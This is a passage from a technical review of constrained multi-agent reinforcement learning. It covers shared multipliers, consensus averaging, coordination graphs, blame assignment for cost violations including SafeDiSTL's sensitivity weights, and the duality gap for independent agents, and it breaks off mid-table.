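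The product of ratios also captures interactions, which an equal split misses. Suppose two cars each enter a junction with probability 0.1, so they crash with probability 0.01. Each wants to raise its probability of entering to 0.5. If only one does so, the crash probability rises by 0.04, to 0.05. If the total allowed increase is 0.08, an equal split gives each car 0.04, and both changes look safe. But if both cars change, the crash probability rises by 0.24, to 0.25. If the second car accounts for the first car's new policy, it predicts that its own change would add 0.20 and rejects that change.

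But the estimate is noisy when the dangerous combination is rare. Under the old policies, both cars enter in only 1% of samples, and each of those samples gets a weight of 25. A batch of 1,000 samples would contain about ten of them, and getting five more or fewer by chance would change the predicted crash probability by about half.

Carrying changes forward can also leave the team stuck at a worse policy. Suppose the team is exactly at its cost limit, agent 1 earns a reward of 0.5 from its last unit of cost, and agent 2 could earn 2 from one more. Moving that unit from agent 1 to agent 2 would add 1.5 to the team's reward. But agent 1 will not give it up, because that would lower the reward in its own step, and agent 2 cannot add a unit without breaking the limit. A common multiplier between 0.5 and 2 avoids this, because it makes agent 1 cut its cost and agent 2 raise its cost.

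A shared multiplier can also cause joint overshoot. When it rises, every agent cuts cost, and each may cut enough to remove the whole excess. In the earlier model of an oscillating multiplier, the policy update changed cost by $10\times(0.5-\lambda)$. If four agents each respond that strongly, the factor of 10 becomes 40. Cost then peaks at 24 instead of 17 and soon settles into a cycle of two iterations at 0 followed by two at 20. Updating the agents in turn does not help unless later updates account for the cost that earlier ones have already removed.

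### Passing cost information down the order

Agents in IsCPO (Okawa et al., 2023) pass on information about a global cost. In the four-agent example, a method like this would stop the last three agents from using the same 2 units again.

The order then determines which agent gets the allowance. Drawing it at random gives every agent an equal chance of going first, but an agent that uses the last unit early in training may keep it, for the reason given above. *SafeDiSTL* points out that neither MACPO nor IsCPO divides the cost of a violation among agents according to how much each influenced it.

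*DeCOM* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) alternates during training between maximizing reward without constraints and satisfying the cost constraints. Its experiments included teams of up to 500 agents. The reward steps in such a scheme need not stay within the cost limits, but the scheme relies on the cost steps to correct any overshoot that the agents' reward updates jointly cause.

### Consensus among neighbors

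All of these schemes require the team's total cost, but in a large network an agent may be able to communicate only with its neighbors. Consensus methods give each agent a local copy of a quantity and have neighbors repeatedly average their copies until they roughly agree.

Safe Dec-PG, from Lu and colleagues (2021), is an early example. Gu and colleagues describe it as a primal-dual method for balancing reward against cost, with decentralized updates over a consensus network. They object that consensus effectively makes neighbors share parameters, which can produce worse policies.

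The objection is sound if neighbors average their policy parameters. Suppose a task needs exactly one of two agents to act. One agent has a score of 3 for acting and the other has −3, so they act with probabilities of about 95% and 5% and succeed 91% of the time. If they average their scores, both scores become zero, each agent acts half the time, and they succeed only 50% of the time. Agents with shared parameters can still behave differently if their observations reveal their roles, so the harm from averaging depends on the task.

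But the objection does not apply to averaging multipliers, because the multipliers for a shared limit should be equal anyway, and two agents can respond to the same multiplier with completely different policies. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) has each agent estimate the multipliers locally and proves that the estimates reach consensus. It tests the method on a cooperative version of the Cournot game, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce.

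In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) average only the multipliers. Their agents are buildings with solar panels and batteries, and the shared constraint limits the average electricity that all $N$ buildings together draw from the grid. Each policy receives the current multiplier as an input and is trained separately on a wide range of multiplier values, so it learns how to act however heavily the constraint is weighted.

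During operation, building $i$ compares its current grid use $u^i$ with an equal share of the limit, then moves its multiplier part of the way towards its neighbors' average $\bar\lambda^i$:

$$\lambda^i\leftarrow\max\!\Big(0,\ \lambda^i+\alpha\Big(u^i-\frac{c}{N}\Big)\Big),\qquad \lambda^i\leftarrow\lambda^i+\kappa\,(\bar\lambda^i-\lambda^i).$$

Averaging the multipliers makes the limit apply to the buildings' total use rather than holding each building to $c/N$. Suppose two buildings share a limit of 20, so $c/N$ is 10, and they use 14 and 6. The first building's multiplier rises by $4\alpha$ and the second's falls by $4\alpha$. These changes largely cancel when the multipliers are averaged. Without averaging, the first building would face growing pressure to cut its use, even though the total is exactly at the limit.

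The multipliers agree only approximately. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ to 0.01. If one of two connected buildings stayed 0.4 above its share and the other 0.4 below, their multipliers would end up about 0.4 apart. That gap is small compared with the range of 0 to 15 that the policies trained on, but a larger difference in demand would widen it. Increasing $\kappa$ or averaging several times per step would narrow it.

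The main test used two weakly connected groups of buildings. One building in each group had double the normal demand, and the limit on grid use was 27% of peak demand. The same policies ran with and without averaging. Both versions kept grid use below the limit, but without averaging the buildings did so only by postponing demand indefinitely, and the multipliers of the two high-demand buildings hit the cap of 15. With averaging, the multipliers converged and the backlog stayed stable. Averaging also worked at limits of 30% and 40%, where the version without it failed, but neither version could meet a limit of 20%.

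This is good evidence for sharing a multiplier, because averaging was the only difference between the two versions. The cost of electricity was also within 0.2% of a centralized controller's. Adapting the multipliers mattered too, since only seven of the 414 sets of policies trained with a fixed pair of multipliers (one for grid use and one for unmet demand) met the grid limit without a growing backlog.

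Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' method scaled to 1,000 agents, while they say that computation had limited Safe Dec-PG's experiments to five. The two figures are not directly comparable, because their method assumes that no agent's action affects another agent's state. That assumption suits buildings on a grid but excludes the ant's legs and cars at a junction.

### Coordination graphs with local multipliers

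A coordination graph connects agents that affect each other and gives each connected group its own value function. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) connects every pair of agents. All pairs share one network, so a larger team does not need more networks. For each pair, the network predicts the future reward and collision cost of every combination of the two agents' actions.

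The agents choose actions by maximizing the sum, over all pairs, of predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted collision cost. Because the collision cost is defined for each pair, this objective already includes the cross-agent term that MAPPO-Lagrangian drops.

Suppose two cars approach a junction. Crossing is worth 1.2 for the first car and 1.0 for the second, a crash has a cost of 1, and $\lambda$ is 2. If both cross, the pair's value is $2.2 - 2 \times 1 = 0.2$. If only the first crosses, it is 1.2, if only the second crosses, it is 1.0, and if both wait, it is zero. The pair can get at most 1.2 if the first car crosses and 1.0 if it waits, so the first car crosses. The pair can get at most 1.0 if the second car crosses and 1.2 if it waits, so the second car waits.

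With more agents, pairs must exchange these best values, because one agent's action affects several pairs. The method uses Max-Sum, an algorithm that repeats the exchange for several rounds. Ten agents with 25 actions each have about 95 trillion joint actions, while ten rounds of Max-Sum take about 280,000 operations. The result is exact if the graph has no loops, but connecting every pair among three or more agents creates loops, so here it is approximate.

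Each agent keeps a local multiplier and raises it when its own collisions exceed the limit. Before the agents choose actions, the algorithm averages all the multipliers and uses the mean for every pair. This prevents two agents from weighting the same collision differently, such as by 0.5 and 2. The averaging must be done centrally, and a gossip version that uses messages between neighbors instead is left for future work.

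The experiments barely test these multipliers. The collision limit in training was zero, and since collisions cannot be negative, a multiplier could only stay where it was or rise towards its cap. The training targets for the reward and cost predictions do not depend on the multiplier, so it affects only which actions the agents try during training. In the evaluation, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues set $\lambda$ by hand to a range of values. This shows how well one trained model can trade reward against collisions, but not whether updating the multipliers locally can produce a safe trade-off.

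In their task, agents move around a square to cover landmarks while avoiding each other. There are as many landmarks as agents. The table compares the method with a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian. For each team size, it shows one of the tested values of $\lambda$. Where there was more than one MAPPO-Lagrangian run to choose from, it shows the one with fewer collisions, except with four agents, where it shows the one with higher coverage.

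| Agents | $\lambda$ | Graph: overlapping pairs per step | Graph: landmarks covered | MAPPO-Lagrangian: overlapping pairs per step | MAPPO-Lagrangian: landmarks covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0037 | 46.2% | 0.0067 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0137 | 38.5% | 0.0139 | 11.2% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.0172 | 22.4% | 0.0188 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0343 | 12.2% | 0.0247 | 12.6% |

The graph method is far ahead with three to six agents. With ten, MAPPO-Lagrangian had fewer collisions and slightly higher coverage than the graph method at $\lambda=2$, and the graph method did not beat it on both measures at any other tested $\lambda$. This contradicts the paper's claim that its method dominates every baseline at every team size. Neither result is reliable with only two training runs per setting. MAPPO-Lagrangian's coverage had a standard deviation of 12.3 percentage points, so one run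 covered about 4% of landmarks and the other about 21%.

The coverage figures also call for caution, because the main text reports 70–82% for three agents at moderate $\lambda$, but the appendix lists nothing above 48%. The baselines may also have been poorly tuned, since even MAPPO without a constraint covered only 8–11% of landmarks with three agents, or roughly one landmark every three or four episodes.

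### Peak limits as well as averages

CMIX, from Liu and colleagues (2021), handles limits on the peak as well as on the average, which matters when agents share a resource. Suppose two machines each draw 6 units of power half the time. Their total draw peaks at 6 if they take turns and at 12 if they run together. The average is 6 either way, so a limit on the average does not encourage taking turns.

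CMIX builds on QMIX, which learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a team value that never falls when an individual value rises. Each agent can then choose its own best action without searching through joint actions. CMIX changes the reward to account for violations of the peak limit. Gu and colleagues make the fair objection that this gives no rigorous guarantee of safety during training, but their own guarantee depends on the faulty Lemma 4.3.

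The way QMIX combines values poses a more specific safety problem, because in any one state QMIX must rank an agent's actions the same way whatever the other agents do. In the junction example with values of 0.2, 1.2, 1.0 and zero, the first car should cross if the second waits and wait if the second crosses, so QMIX cannot represent these values exactly. It can still learn a fixed rule, such as the first car always crossing. It can also learn to take turns if the state shows whose turn it is, because its ranking can change between states.

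## Working out which agent caused a violation

A shared cost measures how badly a team broke a constraint, but not which agent was responsible. The simplest multiplier method broadcasts the cost to all agents, so each subtracts the same weighted cost advantage from its reward advantage. *SafeDiSTL* uses the example of three warehouse robots carrying a payload towards an obstacle. To get past it, one robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards.

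Suppose the payload hits the obstacle and all three robots get the sample's combined advantage of −0.5. Training then makes all three actions less likely, including the two forward pushes that the team needs. If this happens often, the robots learn to stop pushing.

Part of the problem is noise. A broadcast cost gives each agent the right gradient on average, because the effects of the other agents' actions cancel over many samples, but larger teams need more samples. Suppose each agent's action adds either +1 or −1 to the cost advantage, with equal probability. With 200 samples, an agent in a team of three can estimate the effect of its own action to within about 0.1. In a team of 201, the error is about 1, as large as the effect. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for a shared reward, where the other agents'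 exploration makes each agent's gradient very noisy.

More data reduces the noise but may not get the payload moving. If no robot steers sideways, each robot does lower the cost by pushing less. The stall is then a local optimum, like the one involving the truck and the bicycle at the junction, and even assigning blame perfectly would not end it. The robots have to try steering sideways often enough to learn that it works.

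### Delayed and joint causes

The action that causes a violation can come long before it. In *SafeDiSTL*'s transport simulation, the package has a mass of 50 kg (assuming standard units), and each of three robots can push with a force of at most 0.6 newtons along each axis. Together they can change the package's speed by at most 0.0036 m/s in one control step. If the package approaches an obstacle at 0.1 m/s, they need 28 steps to stop it, ignoring friction. The robots may have been braking for more than two seconds when it hits. In that case, the actions closest to the cost made the collision less severe.

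A good cost critic deals with this by predicting the collision as soon as it becomes likely, which assigns the high cost advantage to the original push. Early in training the critic cannot do this, so the estimate relies on measured costs, which are weighted less the later they occur. If the weight falls by 5% per step, a cost 28 steps later counts for 24% of its value. STAS, a 2023 method for rewards, first redistributes an episode's total reward over its time steps, then divides each step's share among the agents.

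Some violations have no single cause. Two cars crash only if both enter the junction, so either driver could have prevented the crash by waiting. In other cases, no agent could have prevented the violation alone. If three robots push a payload into a wall when two would have been enough, the collision would still have happened if any one of them had stopped.

### Candidate signals for blame

The marginal cost advantage compares an agent's action with its usual behavior, averaging over what the other agents might do. It needs a critic that takes the state and the agent's own action. An accurate critic removes the noise from other agents' choices, but it has to keep relearning the average as their policies change.

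A difference reward compares the actual result with what would have happened if one agent had taken a default action, such as applying no force, while the others acted as they did. Foerster and colleagues point out that this usually needs an additional simulation for each agent, and that the right default can be hard to choose. For example, applying no force does not stop a heavy package that is already moving.

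Their method, COMA, uses a critic instead of extra simulations and the agent's own policy instead of a default action. Applied to cost, its counterfactual advantage is

$$Q_C(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid s)\,Q_C(s,b,\mathbf a^{-i}),$$

where $Q_C$ is the expected future cost of a joint action, $b$ runs over agent $i$'s possible actions, and $\mathbf a^{-i}$ contains the actions that the others actually took. The critic takes the others' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of agent $i$. With ten agents and five actions each, that is five outputs instead of about 9.8 million. For continuous actions, the agent can estimate the sum by sampling from its policy.

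In StarCraft battles, COMA did better on average than the other multi-agent actor-critic methods that Foerster and colleagues tested, but the tests measured only reward, not cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian would need a new network to use COMA's formula, because its cost critics predict the cost of a state rather than the cost of a joint action.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the total among all the agents. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) gives the standard formula for agent $i$'s share:

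$$\Phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The sum runs over every group $S$ of the other agents, $n$ is the size of the team, and $v(S)$ is the cost that group $S$ would cause. Equivalently, one can add the agents one at a time, record how much each one changes the cost, and average each agent's changes over all possible orders. The shares sum to the total cost, and an agent that never changes the cost gets zero.

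This removes the dependence on order in the advantage decomposition that HATRPO uses. In the earlier two-agent game, agent 1's share of a joint advantage of 1.25 was 0.35 if it came first and 1.4 if it came second. Agent 1's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.875, and agent 2's is 0.375.

The main drawback of the Shapley value is the number of groups of agents to evaluate, which is 1,024 for ten agents and about a million for twenty. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate only a random sample of groups, and calculate each group's value by giving the absent agents default actions in a central critic. They report large gains over earlier methods on StarCraft II, especially on the harder maps. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the instability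 of existing Shapley methods to learning so many group values. It proposes training the shares to satisfy the Shapley value's defining properties, without calculating the formula.

Gradient sensitivity measures how much the violation would change if an agent changed its action slightly. It needs a smooth cost, such as the depth of a collision, and a differentiable simulator or learned model. One backward pass through an episode gives the sensitivities of every agent at every step, so adding agents increases the computation much less than it does for the Shapley value.

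The table compares these signals in the two joint violations above. Under its policy, each agent enters or pushes with probability 0.5, but in this sample all of them did. The default action is to wait or not push, and the total cost is 1.

| Signal | Two cars, both needed for a crash | Three robots, any two enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal cost advantage | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Counterfactual baseline (COMA) | 0.5 each | 0 |
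| Difference from a default action | 1 each | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.33 each |
| Gradient sensitivity, as a share of the cost | 0.5 each | 0.33 each |

(The last row assumes that the cost depends smoothly on the actions and that the agents have equal influence.)

The zero in the last column does not harm a policy gradient, although it seems to support Li and colleagues' criticism that COMA treats each agent as an independent unit. In samples where only one other robot pushes, the third robot's push decides whether there is a collision. Averaged over all samples, the first three signals produce exactly the same gradient as the broadcast cost. They differ from it, and from each other, only in noise and in their critics' errors.

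Shapley values change the gradient. Entering the junction raises a car's expected cost by 0.5, but its expected Shapley share rises by only 0.25. In the three-robot case, pushing also raises expected cost by 0.5, and the Shapley share rises by 0.33. A larger multiplier could correct either case, but the two cases need different multipliers. So the Shapley value is a good way to divide the team's cost, for instance to turn a shared limit into individual ones, but agents that minimize their Shapley shares are not minimizing the team's cost.

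Counterfactuals can also be used within smaller groups. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' coordination-graph method, described earlier, calculates a counterfactual reward for each agent in a connected pair. This separates the two agents' contributions better than removing both agents at once.

### Teams too large for individual blame

In a very large team, it may make little sense to ask which individual caused a violation. Suppose a zone of a waterway has a limit of 12 ships and holds 14. If the cost is the number of ships over the limit, removing any one ship lowers the cost by 1, so difference rewards assign each ship a blame of 1, or 14 in total for an excess of 2. If the cost is a fixed 1 whenever the zone is over its limit, removing one ship doesn't change the cost, so no ship gets any blame.

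*Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population* (Ling, Singh and colleagues, 2022) models agents that affect each other only through how many agents of each type are in each situation. Ships of the same type that make the same choice in the same zone are therefore interchangeable. With 500 identical ships, 20 zones and three speeds, a method would need at most 60 blame calculations, one for each combination of zone and speed, instead of 500.

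Ling and colleagues found that standard Lagrangian methods do poorly in such teams because they do not identify the agents that contribute most to violations. To address this, they proposed a method called fictitious MARL and tested it on maritime traffic and vehicle network routing. They report that it kept violations low and needed much less data than the best earlier methods. It follows *Credit Assignment For Collective Multiagent RL With Global Rewards*, in which Nguyen, Kumar and Lau developed collective actor-critic methods for rewards that do not split into a separate part for each agent. Singh, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) had already built a maritime traffic simulator from historical data, with individual vessels as agents, in *Multiagent Decision Making For Maritime Traffic Management*.

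Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024) approximate the whole constrained team problem by a mean-field problem, which replaces the individual agents with the distribution of a large population, and prove a bound on the error. The question of which agent caused a violation then no longer arises, because no single agent has a noticeable effect.

Neither approach suits the robots with the payload, because there are only three of them and it matters which side of the payload each one is on.

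### How SafeDiSTL divides a violation

*SafeDiSTL* is a multiplier method for small teams with a shared constraint. Its main addition is a rule that divides the cost among the agents according to gradient sensitivity. The constraint is a formula in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for requirements that hold over time, such as "the package always stays clear of every obstacle". An episode's robustness is the margin by which it meets the requirement, which for this formula is the smallest clearance at any time step. If the robustness is −0.5, the episode's cost is 0.5, and if it is positive, the cost is zero.

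To divide the cost among time steps, the method keeps a running maximum of the violation and assigns each step a cost equal to the increase in that maximum. If the depth of the violation over six steps is 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the costs are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.1, which sum to the peak of 0.5.

These costs are not discounted, so a collision at step 500 counts as much as one at the start. However, a package that overlaps an obstacle to a depth of 0.5 for one step has the same cost as one that stays at that depth for 100 steps. Ignoring duration is reasonable for collisions but would be wrong for energy use or exposure to a toxic substance.

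After each complete episode, the software backpropagates the robustness through the simulated dynamics to every action. The exact smallest clearance depends only on the worst moment, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation that also gives some weight to moments when the clearance was nearly as small. It uses this approximation only to compute the derivatives. The cost and the violation test use the exact minimum.

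Let $z_{i,t}$ be the size of the derivative for agent $i$'s action at step $t$, and let $\Delta c_t$ be the increase in the running maximum at that step. The agent's weight and its part of the cost are

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_k z_{k,t}},\qquad \tilde c_{i,t}=n\,w_{i,t}\,\Delta c_t.$$

If the three robots in the example have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For the increase of 0.3, their costs are $3\times0.6\times0.3=0.54$, 0.27 and 0.09. The factor $n$, here 3, keeps the average cost at 0.3 whatever the weights are. If all the sensitivities are zero, the robots get equal weights.

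Each agent's combined advantage uses its own part of the cost, and training continues as in PPO. One critic predicts the team's cost from the full state. Another predicts each agent's cost from its local observation, and a penalty in training keeps the average of the agents' predictions close to the team prediction. All the cost critics also receive the running maximum, because the cost of a new violation depends on the worst one so far.

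The shared multiplier has to depend on the team's undivided cost. If the limit were 0.2, the third robot's cost of 0.09 would be below it, and a multiplier based on that cost would fall even though the team's cost of 0.3 is too high. A robot's own constraints, such as avoiding obstacles, are not divided among the team, so a robot with a small share of the blame for the package is still responsible for its own collisions.

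### What the weights measure

Sensitivity measures the size of an agent's effect but not its direction. A robot pushing the package away from the obstacle can have as large a weight as one pushing towards it, because a small change in either force would change the clearance by the same amount. The weights therefore set how strongly each agent responds to the cost, but the agent still has to compare episodes to learn which actions lower it. *SafeDiSTL* lists the missing direction as a limitation.

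The package's shape may add a complication. The package is square and the obstacles are round, so when a flat side hits an obstacle, sliding the package slightly sideways does not change the overlap. A robot that could only push sideways may then have a sensitivity near zero during the collision, even though steering was the way to avoid it. The weights should help by protecting this robot from the penalty on forward pushing, but they do not encourage it to steer.

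*SafeDiSTL* also has a weakness in how it handles delayed effects. It differentiates through the whole episode, so a sensitivity includes the later effects of an action, but it divides each cost by the sensitivities of the actions taken at the step where the cost occurs. Suppose robot 1 pushes the package hard and then backs off, and only robot 2 is touching the package when it hits the obstacle 28 steps later. Robot 2 gets nearly all of the cost. Robot 1's cost stays near zero throughout the episode, so it has little reason to stop making that push. With a broadcast cost, robot 1 would get a noisier signal but would eventually learn to push less.

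Dividing the cost can also make the team lose more reward than necessary to reduce it. Suppose the weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the multiplier is 1. Robot 1 could cut the team's cost by 1 with a change that lowers the team's reward by 1.5, and robot 3 could cut it by 1 with a change that lowers the reward by only 0.5. With an undivided cost, robot 3 makes its change and robot 1 does not. With the weights, robot 1's cost falls by $3\times0.6=1.8$, which is more than the 1.5 of lost reward, so it makes its change. Robot 3's cost falls by only $3\times0.1=0.3$, which is less than 0.5, so it does not. The team loses three times as much reward for the same reduction in cost.

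Giving agents different multipliers for one shared limit causes the same waste. *SafeDiSTL* acknowledges in an appendix that preserving the total cost does not make the gradient unbiased. The bias should be small when the agents with low weights have no influence on the violation, as with a robot far from the package. In that case the method mostly removes noise. The bias should be largest when several agents can each reduce the violation but would lose different amounts of reward by doing so.

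### Tests on transport, navigation and traffic

*SafeDiSTL* compares the method with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and unconstrained MAPPO on three tasks, with six training seeds each and the same number of simulation steps for every method within a task.

In the transport task, three robots push a package around one, two or three obstacles to a goal. In navigation, four agents pass through two staggered gaps while staying connected for communication. The longest link in the shortest network joining them all must never exceed 3.325 metres. In traffic, six agents control how many vehicles enter a shared city core from the surrounding regions. The core must stay below about 8,786 vehicles, because above that, congestion cuts its flow to under one vehicle per second.

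For transport and navigation, the table shows safe success, the percentage of episodes that reach the goal without any violation. Both traffic measures are relative to MAPPO.

| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport, 1 obstacle | 8.8% | 0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | 2.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 1.0% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
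| Navigation | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Traffic: completed trips | 1.000 | 0.476 | 0.425 | 0.714 |
| Traffic: time above the limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL avoided violations in 82% of episodes, against 33% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a difference well outside the variation between seeds. It also reached the goal more often (42% against 34%). In navigation, the two methods met the constraint about equally often (55% and 57%), and SafeDiSTL's lead comes from reaching the goal more often (72% against 53%).

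With three obstacles, both methods violated the constraint in most episodes. SafeDiSTL met it in only 17.4% of episodes, slightly less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian at 21.2%. SafeDiSTL's rate of safe success was 1.3 percentage points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 1 point, so six seeds are too few to show that SafeDiSTL is better in this condition.

The baselines could also have been stronger. SafeDiSTL and MAPPO train one policy network for all agents, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train a separate network for each. The agents have similar roles in these tasks, so a shared network can learn from three to six times as much data. (In the earlier comparison of HATRPO with MAPPO, sharing was a disadvantage because the agents needed different policies.) The baselines also use the violation at every step as their cost, while SafeDiSTL uses the running maximum. A long,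 shallow contact can therefore add up to a much higher cost than a brief, deep one for the baselines, while SafeDiSTL treats the deep one as worse.

The MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline follows the published Algorithm 3 and resets its multipliers at the start of each agent's update. The strength of the penalty therefore depends almost entirely on the reset value and the multiplier's learning rate, as shown by the arithmetic on that algorithm. With one obstacle, this baseline had a lower safe success rate than MAPPO, which ignores the constraint. The comparison would have been fairer if the baseline had kept its multipliers between updates, as SafeDiSTL does.

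MACPO's result in transport looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the method. It never reached the goal, yet it violated the constraint in more than 90% of episodes at every number of obstacles. Robots that left the package in place would presumably have satisfied the constraint in nearly every episode. MACPO did much worse than that, so its zero success rate is not good evidence about assigning blame.

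### What the ablations separate

The ablations are a better test of the division itself, because they keep the shared policy network and replace the sensitivities with uniform weights. They also vary the cost (running maximum or violation at each step) and the multiplier's optimizer (a fixed step size or Adam).

| Version | Transport, 1 obstacle: safe success | Navigation: safe success | Traffic: completed trips | Traffic: time above the limit |
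| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6% | 43.9% | 0.714 | 0.003 |
| Uniform, running maximum | 0.2% | 2.6% | 0.786 | 0.005 |
| Uniform, running maximum, Adam | 5.6% | 0.4% | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Uniform, step cost | 0% | 12.0% | 0.388 | 0.00004 |
| Uniform, step cost, Adam | 0% | 10.2% | 0.881 | 0.985 |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the weights. In transport, the uniform version avoided violations in 74% of episodes, not far below SafeDiSTL's 82%, but reached the goal in only 0.5%. This stall is expected from the payload example and is the paper's best evidence that dividing the cost helps. With three obstacles, the uniform versions met the constraint in 50% to 71% of episodes, far more often than SafeDiSTL, but again because they almost never reached the goal.

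In navigation the uniform version failed in the opposite way, reaching the goal in 54% of episodes but breaking the connection in 97%. A persistent multiplier should keep rising while the average cost is over the limit, so either the multiplier hit its cap or the violations were small enough to satisfy the limit on average. The reported results include neither the final multipliers nor the mean costs in navigation, so it is unclear whether uniform weights gave the agents a poor signal or too weak a penalty.

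The traffic results contradict the case for attribution. With uniform weights and the same running-maximum cost, the team completed about 10% more trips than SafeDiSTL (0.786 against 0.714), a difference of about 2.6 times its standard error. The team spent slightly more time above the limit (0.005 against 0.003), but both figures are tiny and vary more between seeds than they differ from each other. Vehicles also spent slightly less time in the network as a whole.

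So SafeDiSTL's lead over MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in traffic cannot be due to its weights. The form of the cost is a better explanation. With uniform weights and a fixed step size, changing from the step cost to the running maximum raised completed trips from 0.388 to 0.786. The step-cost figure is close to the two baselines' results. The optimizer affected safety even more, since with Adam both uniform-weight versions stayed above the limit for almost as long as unconstrained MAPPO.

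The results may differ between tasks because every region in the traffic network feeds the same core. All six agents have some influence on the violation, so there are few to protect from the penalty, and the bias from unequal weights may outweigh the reduction in noise. In transport, a robot that is not touching the package has almost no influence, so unequal weights should help most there. *SafeDiSTL* did not test this explanation.

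The ablations also don't test a version that combines the sensitivities with a step cost, or any other attribution rule. A counterfactual baseline for cost would be the most useful addition because it reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Without that comparison, the transport result shows that sensitivity weights beat uniform ones on that task, but not that differentiating the simulator is the best way to identify which agent caused a violation.

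The method's most demanding requirement is differentiable dynamics. Gradients through the dynamics can be hard to obtain when robots make a lot of contact with objects, and the transport simulator uses artificially smooth contacts. *SafeDiSTL* suggests estimating the sensitivities by finite differences instead, by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation. For three robots with two force components each, that takes six extra simulations per time step. The total could still be manageable, because the method only needs weights at steps where the running maximum rises, and there are no such steps in an episode without a violation.

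## When no multiplier gives the best safe policy

A multiplier method can miss the best safe policy even if it measures every cost exactly and attributes each one to the right agents. The method searches for a penalty weight at which the best safe policy also maximizes reward minus weighted cost among all policies. Such a weight exists for a single agent under mild conditions, but it may not exist when several agents choose their actions independently.

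### Why a single agent has no duality gap

For a given multiplier, the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach is

$$d(\lambda)=\max_\pi\ J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-c\big).$$

A safe policy's cost is at most $c$, so the penalty term cannot lower its value, and $d(\lambda)$ is therefore at least the reward of the best safe policy. The dual value is the lowest $d(\lambda)$ over all non-negative multipliers, and the duality gap is the dual value minus the best safe policy's reward.

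*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero for one agent if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). The result holds even though expected reward is not a concave function of a policy's action probabilities.

The proof avoids the problem by describing a policy through its occupation measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state:

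$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The expected total reward is then a weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\rho(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$, and so is the cost. The occupation measures that one agent can produce form a convex set, so the agent can produce the average $\rho$ of any two of them by taking action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_b\rho(s,b)$.

If one policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 0 and another earns 30 at a cost of 20, then some policy earns 20 at a cost of 10. A graph of the best reward against the cost limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. A multiplier is the slope of a line that touches this curve from above. Because the curve has this shape, such a line exists at every cost limit where Slater's condition holds.

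### A game with a gap

Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and their expected cost may be at most 0.5:

| | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one chooses 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both choose 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agents independently choose 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is $pq$ and the limit requires $(1-p)(1-q)\ge 0.5$. The best product policy has $p=q=1-\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.293$ and an expected reward of 0.086. If the agents instead both choose 1 when a shared coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, their expected reward and expected cost are both 0.5.

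Independent agents waste most of their cost allowance on mismatches. When each agent chooses 1 with probability 0.293, exactly one of them does so in 41% of rounds, and those rounds incur the full cost but earn no reward.

The policies "both always choose 1" and "both always choose 0" are product policies, but an equal mixture of them is not, because agents that each independently choose 1 half the time mismatch in half of the rounds. So the set of occupation measures that independent agents can produce is not convex, and the single-agent proof does not apply.

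To find the dual value, note that the Lagrangian is linear in $p$ for a fixed $q$, and the reverse, so some pair of definite choices always maximizes it. Both choosing 1 gives $1-0.5\lambda$, both choosing 0 gives $0.5\lambda$, and a mismatch gives $-0.5\lambda$. Hence

$$d(\lambda)=\max(1-0.5\lambda,\ 0.5\lambda),$$

which is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 0.5. The gap is $0.5-0.086=0.414$. The best safe product policy sits exactly on the cost limit, so its Lagrangian value is 0.086 at every multiplier, while something else always reaches 0.5 or more.

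The gap depends on the cost limit:

| Cost limit | Best reward, independent choices | Best reward, shared coin | Gap |
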